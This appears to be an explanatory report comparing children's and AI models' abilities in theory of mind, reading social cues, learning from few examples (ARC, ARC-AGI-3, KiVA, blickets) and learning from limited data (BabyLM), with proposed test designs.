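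The children's scores are a weak standard. Seven- and eight-year-olds averaged only 0.45 out of 1 on the first-order task, which most children pass at age four. They had to read the story on a screen and type both an answer and a reason, and the reason was worth two of the three points. A child who typed "in her box" and left the reason blank got 0.33. A model that outscored the children on Sally-Anne may therefore have done so mainly by writing better explanations.

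### Strachan's wider set of tests

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the open-weight model LLaMA2-70B with a total of 1,907 adults. They gave each model five kinds of written test in 15 separate chats. Every model, like the adults, got nearly all the false-belief questions right. GPT-4 did better than the adults on irony, hints and Strange Stories.

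GPT-4 did worse on faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes in and calls them horrible. The key question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new. GPT-4 recognized that Jill would be hurt, but often answered that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew. Only two of the 349 answers the researchers examined from the GPT models said that the speaker did know. When the researchers instead asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every story right, so it could evidently make the inference but was too cautious to commit to it.

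LLaMA2-70B outscored the human participants on the faux pas test, though it had been the weakest model on the other tests. The correct answer to the key question is always no, so a model biased towards answering that people didn't know something will score well without understanding anything. Further tests suggested that this bias explained LLaMA2-70B's score.

Strachan and colleagues also gave Ullman's altered stories to 757 people, who failed half of the alterations. Some of the changes clearly aren't trivial, at least in writing, although Ullman's argument assumes that they are for anyone with a theory of mind.

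### Do the altered stories still defeat current models?

Newer models can mostly handle the kinds of changes Ullman made to theory-of-mind stories. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini on new stories with the same kinds of changes, in case the models had trained on Ullman's. When Claude could reason before answering, it got full marks on the stories about a see-through shoebox, a driver who can't read, a friend's warning and a label that the character wrote himself. With reasoning switched off, it lost marks on most of them. GPT-5 got a few questions wrong, such as which way the driver who can't read the road sign will turn.

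The models still did poorly on two kinds of story. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and goes to school. Lin moves the flower to an aquarium, and Adu comes back. In the other, the flower is on top of a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu should be able to see the flower in both cases, but the models said he would look where he had left it. GPT-5 got half marks on the first story, and every other score was zero.

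De Haan and colleagues think these stories require the reader to picture the scene. That fits with an earlier study, *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, in which Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-bag story a little at a time. They concluded that models often fail because they don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. The shoebox story, which the newer models handled well, states outright that you can see what is inside.

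But the stories are partly to blame. They say that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away and never mention him looking around, so a reader could reasonably suppose that he walks straight to the bag. De Haan and colleagues didn't test the stories on people, and after Strachan's result we can't safely assume that people would get them right. A fairer version would add that Adu looks around the room, as Ullman did in one of his.

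More ordinary false-belief tasks leave little to measure. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 estimated how likely a character was to look in each container. It gave the right one almost 100%, whether the story came as text or pictures, while GPT-4o was inconsistent.

Some newer tests require more than answering questions about a story. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), the player has to plan and act to get someone else to believe something. The paper's statistics imply that GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time on tasks involving false beliefs, compared with 55% for people, 36% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models released around the same time can therefore differ widely when they have to use what they know about other minds.

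Models also do well on written tests of emotional intelligence. The October 2026 paper *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* cites a study in which six models averaged 81% on five such tests. The human average was 56%, though that figure came from the people who took the tests when they were first developed.

### How models get the right answer

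A model could pass a false-belief test by tracking what people believe, or by some other method that works equally well on the test's stories. To find out which, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, looked inside two open-weight models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B. They found a group of components that respond when a description of the world no longer matches the world. These components respond to out-of-date photographs as well as false beliefs. If someone photographs a cat on a chair and the cat then moves to the bed, the photograph still shows it on the chair, and understanding this doesn't require a theory of mind.

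Sahin and colleagues don't rule out that the models also have some machinery just for beliefs. A general mismatch detector is a legitimate way to reach the right answer, but it limits what we can conclude from a pass. In people, the two abilities don't always occur together. Psychologists found in the early 1990s that many autistic children who failed false-belief tasks had no trouble with the photograph tasks. If a model passes both in the same way, its success with Sally and Anne is little reason to expect that it will also recognize embarrassment or boredom.

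### Noticing a cue instead of reading about it

The hardest part of many social situations is noticing what matters. Written stories remove this step because the author has already chosen the important details and put them into words. A reader told that "Maya glanced at the door" only has to work out what the glance means.

The gaze test shows how much difference this makes. Its researchers used 900 pictures and tested 111 vision-language models, along with 59 people who answered 45 questions each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models on a main set of pictures and for people in a pilot study of about the same difficulty.

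| | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94 | 88 | 76 |
| Gaze-LLE (a specialized gaze program) | 78 | 67 | 47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 46 | 31 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 41 | 30 |
| Guessing | 50 | 33 | 25 |

GPT-5.2 reads gaze only slightly better than GPT-4o, which is well over a year older, so gaze reading did not improve along with performance on the written tests. The models mostly went by the direction of the head and ignored the eyes. By contrast, Michael Tomasello and colleagues found in 2007 that human infants of 12 and 18 months relied almost entirely on the eyes to follow an adult's gaze, while great apes relied mainly on the head.

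Gaze-LLE had matched people on an older benchmark of internet photographs. People in such photographs usually face what they are looking at, and there is often only one interesting thing to look at, so a program can do well without reading the eyes. GPT-5.2 is a year old, and newer models may do better.

Results on reading faces are more mixed. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, people see a photograph of just the eyes and choose one of four words for what the person is thinking or feeling. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues reported that GPT-4o outscored people on this test but did worse than people when the photographs were upside down. The test has been on the internet for years, so GPT-4o's training data may include the upright photographs and their answers. Choosing among four words for a posed photograph also doesn't show whether a system can read an expression that lasts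 half a second during a conversation.

Video comes closer to real life. In 2025 Kathy Garcia, Leyla Isik and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University showed people three-second clips of everyday scenes and asked them to rate features such as whether the people in the clips were communicating. The researchers then tested how well more than 350 AI models predicted the ratings. Models that worked from the images or video predicted the social ratings poorly. Language models did better, but they worked from captions written by people, so once again a person had already picked out what to describe. Many of the models were small or specialized, and the results are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

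Tone of voice is harder to test because a model can often work out the answer from the words alone. In 2019 Santiago Castro and colleagues collected 690 clips from television comedies, half of them sarcastic. Programs that combined the words with the sound or picture made up to 13% fewer errors than programs that used only one of the three. The programs are long out of date, but the result suggests that transcripts leave out useful information. A cleaner test would use two recordings of the same sentence, one sincere and one sarcastic. A tester can do the same for pointing by photographing a table of objects several times and moving only the finger. According to Blakemore, babies begin to understand at about nine months that a point or a look refers to something, so a model that failed this test would lack a very basic skill.

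### Does Maya want to leave?

Suppose that Leo and Maya, both fourteen, are talking after school. Leo is in the middle of a long story, and Maya wants to go home but is too polite to say so. Most fourteen-year-olds would probably notice that she wants to leave. To find out whether an AI system does, a tester could show it a film of two actors playing the scene and ask whether Maya more likely wants to stay or to leave. The question asks which is more likely because GPT-4 was excessively cautious when asked about faux pas.

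One clip would prove very little, because a system might say "leave" either because the question hints at it or because people who pick up their bags are usually about to go. The tester therefore films the scene four times with the same words.

| Clip | Maya's bag | Maya's voice and body | What she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | she puts it on her shoulder | flat voice, edges away | to leave |
| 2 | she puts it on her shoulder | lively voice, moves closer | to stay |
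| 3 | it stays on the floor | flat voice, edges away | to leave |
| 4 | it stays on the floor | lively voice, moves closer | to stay |

The tester should give a point only when a system answers correctly on all four clips, much as Kosinski did with his eight versions. If each clip counted separately, a system could score 50% by always saying "leave" or by judging only from the bag. A system that reads only the transcript would also score 50% if it gave the same answer each time, since the words are the same in every clip. When all four answers must be right, these three systems score zero, and one that flips a coin gets a point one time in sixteen. A system that is right 90% of the time on each clip, independently, gets a point about 66% of the time.

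The rule "flat voice means leave" still gives the right answer for all four clips, so the test also needs sets of clips that break it. In one, Maya's voice could be flat because she has had bad news, and she could want Leo to stay. The tester should also show every clip to a separate group of fourteen-year-olds and drop any that most of them interpret differently from what the actor intended.

Even this test gives the system a strong hint, because the question mentions leaving. Nobody asks Leo that question while he is telling his story. A harder version puts the system in Leo's place on a video call with the actor playing Maya. In half of the calls, she starts to show that she wants to go, and the tester records whether the system offers to wrap up within, say, 20 seconds. In the other half, she wants to stay, and the tester records whether the system makes the same offer during the same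 stretch of the call.

The test needs both the calls in which Maya wants to leave and those in which she wants to stay. If a system offers to wrap up in 18 of 20 calls when she wants to leave and in 16 of 20 when she wants to stay, its offers are little evidence that it can read her cues. If it offers in only 2 of the 20 calls when she wants to stay, it has very probably noticed something about her. Fourteen-year-olds should take both versions as well. They may well do worse on the call than on the clips, because someone busy telling a story can miss what would be obvious on film.

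## Can AI systems learn a new task from a few examples or a short instruction?

In 2024, eight-year-olds were better than the leading language models at applying a simple rule to an alphabet they had never seen. By late 2026, the best models could solve similar puzzles almost perfectly and finish unfamiliar computer games in fewer moves than a typical adult player. It is less clear how much they gain from a short lesson, and they usually lose what it taught them once the session ends.

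### Being told, being shown and finding out

Suppose a twelve-year-old wants to learn a new card game. If someone tells her the rules, she only has to follow instructions she already understands. If she watches a few rounds, she has to infer the rules from examples. If she starts playing and sees which moves the others allow, she also has to decide what to try.

A tester can separate these abilities by inventing a game with a hidden rule, giving participants different kinds of help, such as a few examples or a short instruction, and then setting them all the same new problem. A model would need a fresh session for each kind of help.

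| Help | What a good score suggests |
|---|---|
| none | the learner already knew the rule or could guess it |
| the rule in words | it can follow the instruction |
| a few solved examples | it can infer the rule |
| free play without explanation | it can find out how the game works |

A learner that succeeds when told the rule but fails after seeing examples has trouble inferring rules. If it fails even when told the rule, it has trouble applying the rule or perceiving the parts of the task correctly. If it does well with neither the rule nor examples, its scores with them don't measure learning.

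### Letter puzzles in unfamiliar alphabets

Word analogies, such as "horse goes with stable, so what goes with chicken?", can test inference from an example. Adults say "chicken coop", while young children often say "egg", which they associate with chickens. *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?*, by Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues, compared eight language models with 14,006 Dutch children aged 7 to 12 and found that the models did at least as well as the children. But language models have read far more than any child, which gives them an advantage with words.

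Letter puzzles need much less knowledge. If ab changes to ac, what does gh change to? Most people say gi, because the second letter moves one place along the alphabet. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, gave such puzzles to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models. After being given the order of each alphabet, everyone attempted five puzzles in each of three alphabets: the ordinary one, the Greek one and a made-up one of keyboard symbols. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

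| | Ordinary | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

The children did about equally well in all three alphabets, but every model did worse in Greek and worse still with symbols. The models could still repeat a symbol when the rule called for it, which doesn't depend on the alphabet's order, but they had more trouble moving backward or skipping a place. Claude 3.5 could name the symbol before or after another about equally well in all three alphabets, so it could read the order from the list, but it often failed to use that order in a puzzle.

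The test put the models at a disadvantage in some ways. They could write only about ten tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, too few to work through the problem first. The scoring also counted some defensible answers as wrong. Someone who thinks the rule is "change the last letter to c" will turn gh into gc, which fits the example. The children and adults almost never answered this way, but GPT-4o did 13% of the time. Counting those answers as correct would raise its overall score from 65% to 78%, compared with 66% for the children. However, the models got a worked example that the children did not.

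The University of Amsterdam announced that the children had scored 67% and the AI models 34%. Those figures are only for the problems with symbols, and three of the four models beat the children on problems in the ordinary alphabet. The announcement's claim of a fundamental difference between human and artificial reasoning now looks premature.

In November 2026, Long, Xu and Parhi tested five newer models on letter puzzles in a scrambled alphabet (*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*). Some puzzles required putting letters in order or replacing one that was out of place. In the harder set, which used letters two places apart, GPT-5.4 got 97% right, Kimi K3 85%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 76%, Qwen3.8-27B 63% and GLM-5.3 30%. People in an earlier study averaged 51.5%.

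No children took this version, and scrambled letters are not quite the same as symbols. But both tests require the solver to use an unfamiliar order given in the question. The best models can now do this, so the weakness Stevenson and colleagues found was not a permanent limit of language models.

### KiVA: one example, then a new toy

In *KiVA*, Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues (2024) tested whether children and models could learn a rule from a single pair of pictures. A toy might change color or size, turn, flip over, or gain or lose a copy of itself. The children and models answered three multiple-choice questions about what kind of thing changed, exactly how it changed, and what the same change would do to a different toy.

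The 42 children were between three and five, averaging about four, and each solved ten puzzles. They did clearly better than chance on all three questions. The models were good at the first question but did worse on each one after it. OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the four, did worse than the children when the change involved number or reflection.

Yiu and colleagues then told the models the correct rule before the last question. The models still failed on number, rotation and reflection, so they had trouble applying the rule to a picture as well as inferring it. Showing them two solved examples of each kind of change didn't help either.

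Later results vary widely between models. *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered all three questions correctly on 76% of 700 KiVA puzzles, compared with 35% for GPT-4o and 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a separate program worked out the rule and supplied it as a hint, Gemini's score rose only to 79% and GPT-4o's to 42%. All three models are well behind those of late 2026, and they may have trained on the puzzles, which are public. No children's score is available for getting all three questions right, so it isn't clear what age 76% corresponds to.

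### How an ARC puzzle works

François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, published the ARC puzzles in 2019. They work like the simpler ConceptARC puzzles and usually give two to four examples before the test grid. In this invented puzzle, B is blue, R is red and dots are black.

```
Example 1                 Example 2                 Test
. . . . .   . . . . .     . . B . .   . . R . .     . . . . B
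B . . . . → R . . . .     B . B . . → B . R . .     . . B . B → ?
B . B . .   R . B . .     B . B . .   B . R . .     B . B . B
```

In the first example, the leftmost column turns red. In the second, the leftmost column stays blue even though it is two squares high, which rules out both "color the leftmost column" and "color any column at least two squares high". "Color the tallest column" fits both examples, so the right-hand column of the test grid should turn red. The solver has to produce the whole grid, which makes lucky guesses very unlikely.

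The original puzzles are too hard for most young children. In *Do large language models solve ARC visual analogies like people do?*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues (2024) therefore made 16 easier puzzles with one example each, which visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam solved on tablets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The models' scores are averages over 26 models on the simple set and 20 on the harder one.

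| | Ages 3–5 | 6–8 | 9–11 | 12 and over | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (3 × 3 grids) | 17 | 50 | 74 | 80 | 33 |
| Harder (5 × 5 grids) | | 56 | 74 | 65 | 12 |

On the simple set, the average model scored between the youngest children and those aged six to eight, though GPT-4 did far better than most of the others. All of these models are now very old. The human scores are rough because parents sometimes helped and younger children went on to the harder set only if they wanted to. That choice may be why those aged six to eight did better on the harder set than on the simple one. The oldest group included adults up to 76, so its scores don't show what adolescents can do.

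When they made mistakes, young children and models both often copied one of the grids they had seen. Older children and adults more often had the right idea but made a slip, such as using the wrong color. The models rarely made such slips and often merged the grids instead. Because they received the colors as numbers, some even subtracted teal (4) from purple (6) to get orange (2), a mistake that a child looking at colored squares could hardly make.

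### ARC scores through 2026

Language models did poorly on ARC for years. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) cites tests in which the best models solved 10% to 12% of the puzzles from parts of ARC, and a study in which people solved 84%.

A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. People take about five minutes to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for one of the originals. In May 2025 the best models scored 3%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). By November 17, 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on the original test, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. ARC Prize is the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop started to run these tests and an annual competition. The competition's winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026, and the winning programs can run offline, according to Faisal's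 *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

Some of the gain may come from practice. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains that a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, perhaps millions of times. The foundation believes something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly used ARC's number code for the colors, though nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC. A model with that much practice may already know most of the rules that the examples are supposed to teach, so a high score is weaker evidence that it can learn from a few examples.

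### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, tests whether a player can find out how something works by trying it. It consists of 135 small games on a grid of colored squares. Players can press a few keys or click on a square. They are told only that this is a game and the goal is to win it, not how to win or what the keys and clicks do. Each game has several levels, and later levels build on what the player should have learned in earlier ones.

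To score well, a player must learn without much trial and error. The score for each completed level is

S = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions a typical person needed and a is the number the AI took. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Doing better than the person earns a small bonus, and later levels count for more.

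When ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize (2026) wrote that humans score 100% on it and the leading AI models 0.26%. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of up to 99.9%.

| Date | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | standard | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | keeps its reasoning | 99.9% |
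| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | keeps its reasoning | 100% |

In the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. OpenAI objected to this in July, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a setup in which GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and could condense a long history. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted general settings like these as fair, provided that they weren't developed for this test and were available to all customers. The setup that keeps the reasoning is also better for comparing models with people, because people usually remember why they made their last move.

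The claim that humans score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 means that at least two people finished every game, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers 458 members of the public. Most individuals did much worse than 100%. On the 25 public games, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and only 2 of 14 players finished the game that appeared hardest. The secret games used to test AI models are even harder.

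GPT-6 Astra did better than most of the people tested. In the setup that keeps its reasoning, it also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That median includes only people who completed the level, so on hard levels it reflects the better players. ARC Prize found that once the best models figure out how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

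An earlier result shows how much finding a strategy differs from following one. In a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% inside software that people had built around strategies for such games. It could evidently see the grid and make the moves, but it needed people to supply the strategy. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the software.

The participants varied in age, but ARC Prize doesn't break down their results by age, so a score can't be converted to a mental age or compared with the scores of fourteen-year-olds. The games are also simpler than most situations in which adolescents find things out, because the same action always has the same effect and there is always a way to win.

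### Blickets

Psychologists have used a box called a blicket detector to study how children find things out. Gopnik and David Sobel introduced it in 2000. The box lights up or plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are on top of it. The child has to work out which objects are blickets and how the box works.

Suppose a child puts a ring, a triangle and a half dome on the box one at a time, and nothing happens. If a single blicket is enough to set off the box, none of the three is a blicket. But the box may need two blickets at once, and the child can find this out only by trying combinations. If the ring and triangle together set it off, and neither works with the half dome, the ring and triangle are the blickets. The child has also learned that a box can require two blickets, which may help with the next box.

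Kosoy and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, built a virtual detector that both children and computer programs could use. Children first watched two detectors at work. Some saw evidence that a detector might need either one blicket or a combination, and others saw evidence that left the rule unclear. The children then explored a third detector freely and said which objects were blickets. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) takes the variety in their exploration as a sign that they were considering many possible rules.

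According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), programs that learned by reward or imitation at first did badly, handling rules from their training but not new ones, and GPT-3 and PaLM could not work out the rule from a description of events. By 2025, agents based on language models could work out the rule when one blicket was enough to set off the detector, but failed when it needed a combination. Adults have a similar bias. In 2014, Christopher Lucas and colleagues found that four- and five-year-olds were better than adults at learning that a detector needed two blickets at once.

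In this rare case, young children beat both adults and machines, perhaps because they have fewer fixed ideas about how things work. The agents are from 2025, and models that can master ARC-AGI-3 would probably do better. Blickets are also well known enough to appear in training data, so a new test should use a different device and an unusual rule, such as one in which the order of the objects matters.

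### New uses for tools

Finding out how things work also helps people put familiar objects to new uses. In 2023 Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik asked children, adults and language models to solve problems without the usual tool. In one problem, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove. The ruler is what people most associate with a compass, but tracing around the teapot would work. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85% of the time and adults about 95%, compared with 76% for GPT-4 and less for the other models.

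Even then, GPT-4 was not far behind the children, and picking a good idea from three options is easier than coming up with one. A test in which the solver had to find the tool and use it would reveal more. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* compared children aged 6 to 10 with two programs trained with rewards, on 40 tasks in a simulated world. The children did better overall, but both groups did poorly on the hardest tasks, which included pulling in a reward with a hook. No age group did significantly better than another, so these tasks could not be used to tell whether a machine was more like a six-year-old or a ten-year-old.

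### Gopnik's case that models imitate and children discover

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik concluded from such experiments that language models are a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, which passes on what people already know. Children also learn by imitating others, but they can discover things nobody has told them, because they act on the world and see what happens. On this view, a model should do well when the answer is already in its training data and badly when it has to discover the answer itself.

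This fitted the evidence in 2023 quite well, and the paper's title qualified the claim with "yet".

By 2026 there was strong evidence against the view that models only pass on existing knowledge. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, according to OpenAI. The conjecture says that if no single link's removal would cut a network in two, you can choose a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this since the 1970s without success, so the model couldn't have copied an existing proof.

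The proof builds on mathematics that people wrote down, but this is a weak defense of Gopnik's view because human mathematicians build on it too. A better defense is that a mathematician can check a proof by reasoning alone, whereas children learn how things work by experimenting. ARC-AGI-3 weakens this defense, since models now learn the rules of unfamiliar games by acting and watching the results.

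The remaining part of Gopnik's contrast mostly concerns curiosity and the physical world. The ARC-AGI-3 models were told to win, whereas toddlers explore without being asked, for example by banging a spoon on every surface in the kitchen. A tester could give a model a virtual blicket detector and no goal, then see whether it tries anything and whether it has learned how the detector works.

### Learning from a short lesson

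Few experiments give people and models the same lesson, with an explanation, a few worked examples and then a new problem, though KiVA comes close. It guides the solver toward the rule by asking what changed and how it changed. Another 20 children who skipped those questions did worse at predicting what would happen to the new toy. With the questions, o1 did better on rotation, worse on reflection and equally well on number.

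In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues compared language models with a person more directly, using a much longer lesson. They gave the models and one of the researchers the same grammar book, word list and example sentences for Kalamang, an Indonesian language with fewer than 200 speakers. The researcher translated new sentences better than any of the models. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro translated about as well as that person.

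Later that year, Seth Aycock and colleagues separated the book's explanations from its example sentences. The models got almost all of their benefit from the examples. A model can therefore do well after a lesson without learning much from the explanation. The same may be true of some people, but one human learner is too few to tell.

A study of short lessons should also test both the children and the models beforehand. Suppose a fourteen-year-old scores 20% before the lesson and 70% after it, while a model goes from 65% to 75%. The model has the higher final score, but the lesson helped the fourteen-year-old far more.

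### Does the model remember the lesson?

Using a language model normally doesn't change its parameters. A lesson becomes part of the text the model works from, and the model can use it as long as it stays there. Stevenson and colleagues found that most of the models they tried did better when earlier puzzles and answers were left in the conversation than when each puzzle started a new one. A new session starts without the lesson unless someone has saved it.

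Many AI products save notes from earlier conversations and give them to the model later, but the model remembers nothing else from those conversations. Notes may be enough for a simple rule, since "color the tallest column" is all anyone needs to solve the invented puzzle. They are less useful for anything that is hard to put into words. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with only its own notes and 99.9% when it kept its reasoning, which suggests that even a very capable model's notes leave out things it will need.

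A developer can make a lesson last by training the model on it, but this happens separately, after the conversation, if at all. Children keep some of what they learn without such a step, though they also forget a lot.

To measure retention, a tester could teach a rule to children and a model, then give both a new problem a week later without repeating the lesson. The model should take the later test twice, once with any notes saved by the product it runs in and once without. Without notes, the same version of the model should do no better than it did before the lesson. If it does better, the new problem is probably easier than the one used before the lesson, and the children's scores will also overstate how much they retained.

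## Should a fair test count how much experience each learner has had?

A child has heard about 50 million words by age five, while a large language model of 2025 may have trained on more than 20 trillion. Most comparisons between children and AI systems are based only on final scores. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, thinks a test of intelligence must account for this difference in experience.

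### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a known task, either by building in the solution or by supplying enough practice. A high score may then reflect the developer's effort more than the system's own ability to cope with something new. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, given what the learner already knew and how much experience it had. His full formula is long, but a simplified version is

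I = average over tasks of (S × D) / (P + E)

Here S is the skill the learner reaches, D is how far the test differs from anything the learner has prepared for, P is the learner's prior knowledge, and E is its experience. Chollet counts information as experience only if it is relevant to the task and new to the learner, so hearing the same sentence a thousand times adds very little to E.

Suppose two programs learn an unfamiliar board game, and each then wins 80% of its games against the same opponents. On an invented scale, both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge. The first gains 10 units of experience from practice and the second gains 390. If D is 1 for both, the first program scores 80 / 20 = 4 and the second scores 80 / 400 = 0.2. By this measure the first is 20 times as intelligent, even though both win equally often.

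If the first program's designers also built in a strategy guide worth 380 units, its result drops to 0.2 too, because the guide supplied what the other program gained from practice.

The simplified formula can give the highest score to a weak player. A program that wins only 10% of its games after one unit of knowledge and experience scores 10, more than either of the others. Chollet's full version avoids this by fixing a level of skill and measuring how much knowledge and experience each learner needs to reach it.

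A more serious problem is that nobody can measure a learner's priors (P) and experience (E) as Chollet defines them. His definitions use the length of the shortest program that solves the task, which no general method can calculate. Researchers therefore count easier things, such as hours, examples or words. ARC is designed to keep both P and E small, though practice on similar puzzles undermines this.

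### Counting words

The figure of 50 million words by age five comes from *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), which cites evidence that children process grammar much as adults do by that age. By 12 or 13 the total is roughly 100 million. The table compares some well-known models with the five-year-old.

| Model | Year | Words in training (approximate) | Ratio to 50 million |
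|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2018 | 3 billion | 60 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 200 billion | 4,000 |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 1.5 trillion | 30,000 |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 27 trillion | 540,000 |

The last two figures are converted from the developers' counts of 2 trillion and 36 trillion tokens, at about three words to every four tokens. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, says that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At 10 million words a year, that is about 920 billion words.

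Children differ widely in how much they hear, but even a tenfold error in the 50 million figure would leave the newer models with thousands of times more experience. The larger problem is that, by Chollet's standard, most of Qwen3's training text shouldn't count as experience with English grammar. The text covers 119 languages and a lot of computer code, and the model learned many things from it that no five-year-old knows. It would be fairer to give a model about as many words as a child hears and see how much it learns.

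### What models learn from a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge has limited the amount of training text every year since 2023. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the latest rules. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track, and may go through them about ten times. A new track divides the 100 million among English, Dutch and Chinese. Models may also learn from pictures or from a larger model's feedback, but any text the larger model writes counts toward the limit.

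The official English text only loosely resembles the language children encounter. About 28% of it comes from conversations with children, and the rest includes children's stories, simple Wikipedia articles and movie subtitles. The organizers cleaned the text for 2026 after researchers found racist and sexualized passages in it.

BLiMP, one of the main tests, consists of sentence pairs such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90%, and a majority vote among them scores 96%.

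That is impressive for so little text, but GPT-BERT learns partly by filling in blanks using the words on both sides, while a child hears words in order. The best model that only predicts the next word scored 75% after training on 100 million words. Ten passes through that text also expose a model to a billion words, whereas a child hears most sentences once. Wilcox (2025), a paper by the challenge's organizers, concludes that models can learn robust grammar from about as many words as a human learner gets, though not yet in a way that plausibly resembles human learning.

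Models do much worse on the constructions that linguists find most revealing. To turn "the boy who is smiling is tall" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front. A learner that has heard only simple sentences might follow a simpler rule and move the first "is", which gives "is the boy who smiling is tall?" Children rarely make this mistake. Models trained on conversations with children tended to follow the simpler rule, and models trained on up to 50 million words scored barely above chance on a separate test of forming questions.

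Progress has also been uneven. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that no new model in the 100-million-word track beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner. The best new model averaged 39.0 across all the tests, while the strongest version of GPT-BERT averaged 43.5. But in the 10-million-word track, two new models averaged 42.3, up from 37.4 for the best earlier model. Another study from that year's workshop found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for example by saying something irrelevant.

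### The headlines of August 2026

In August, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* that infants are much better at learning language than today's chatbots. The next day, Sina's *研究发现婴儿语言学习能力远胜AI聊天机器人，学习效率也大幅领先* (2026) made the same claim in China, with a headline attributing it to research.

Both articles summarize an August 24 *MIT Technology Review* article based on interviews with researchers. Neither mentions a new experiment, so the headlines apparently weren't based on new measurements. Their only figures come from Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford University. He estimated that toddlers start producing clear sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, and said that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would be a "nonsense generator" after training on 30 million words.

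Older evidence, including BabyLM, still supports the main claim well. Frank's description of GPT-2 is fair if it refers to conversation, but such a model does learn some grammar. GPT-2 was the next-word model that scored 75% on BLiMP, which tests whether a model can choose the better of two sentences, a much easier task than producing a sensible one.

### Learning from one child's camera

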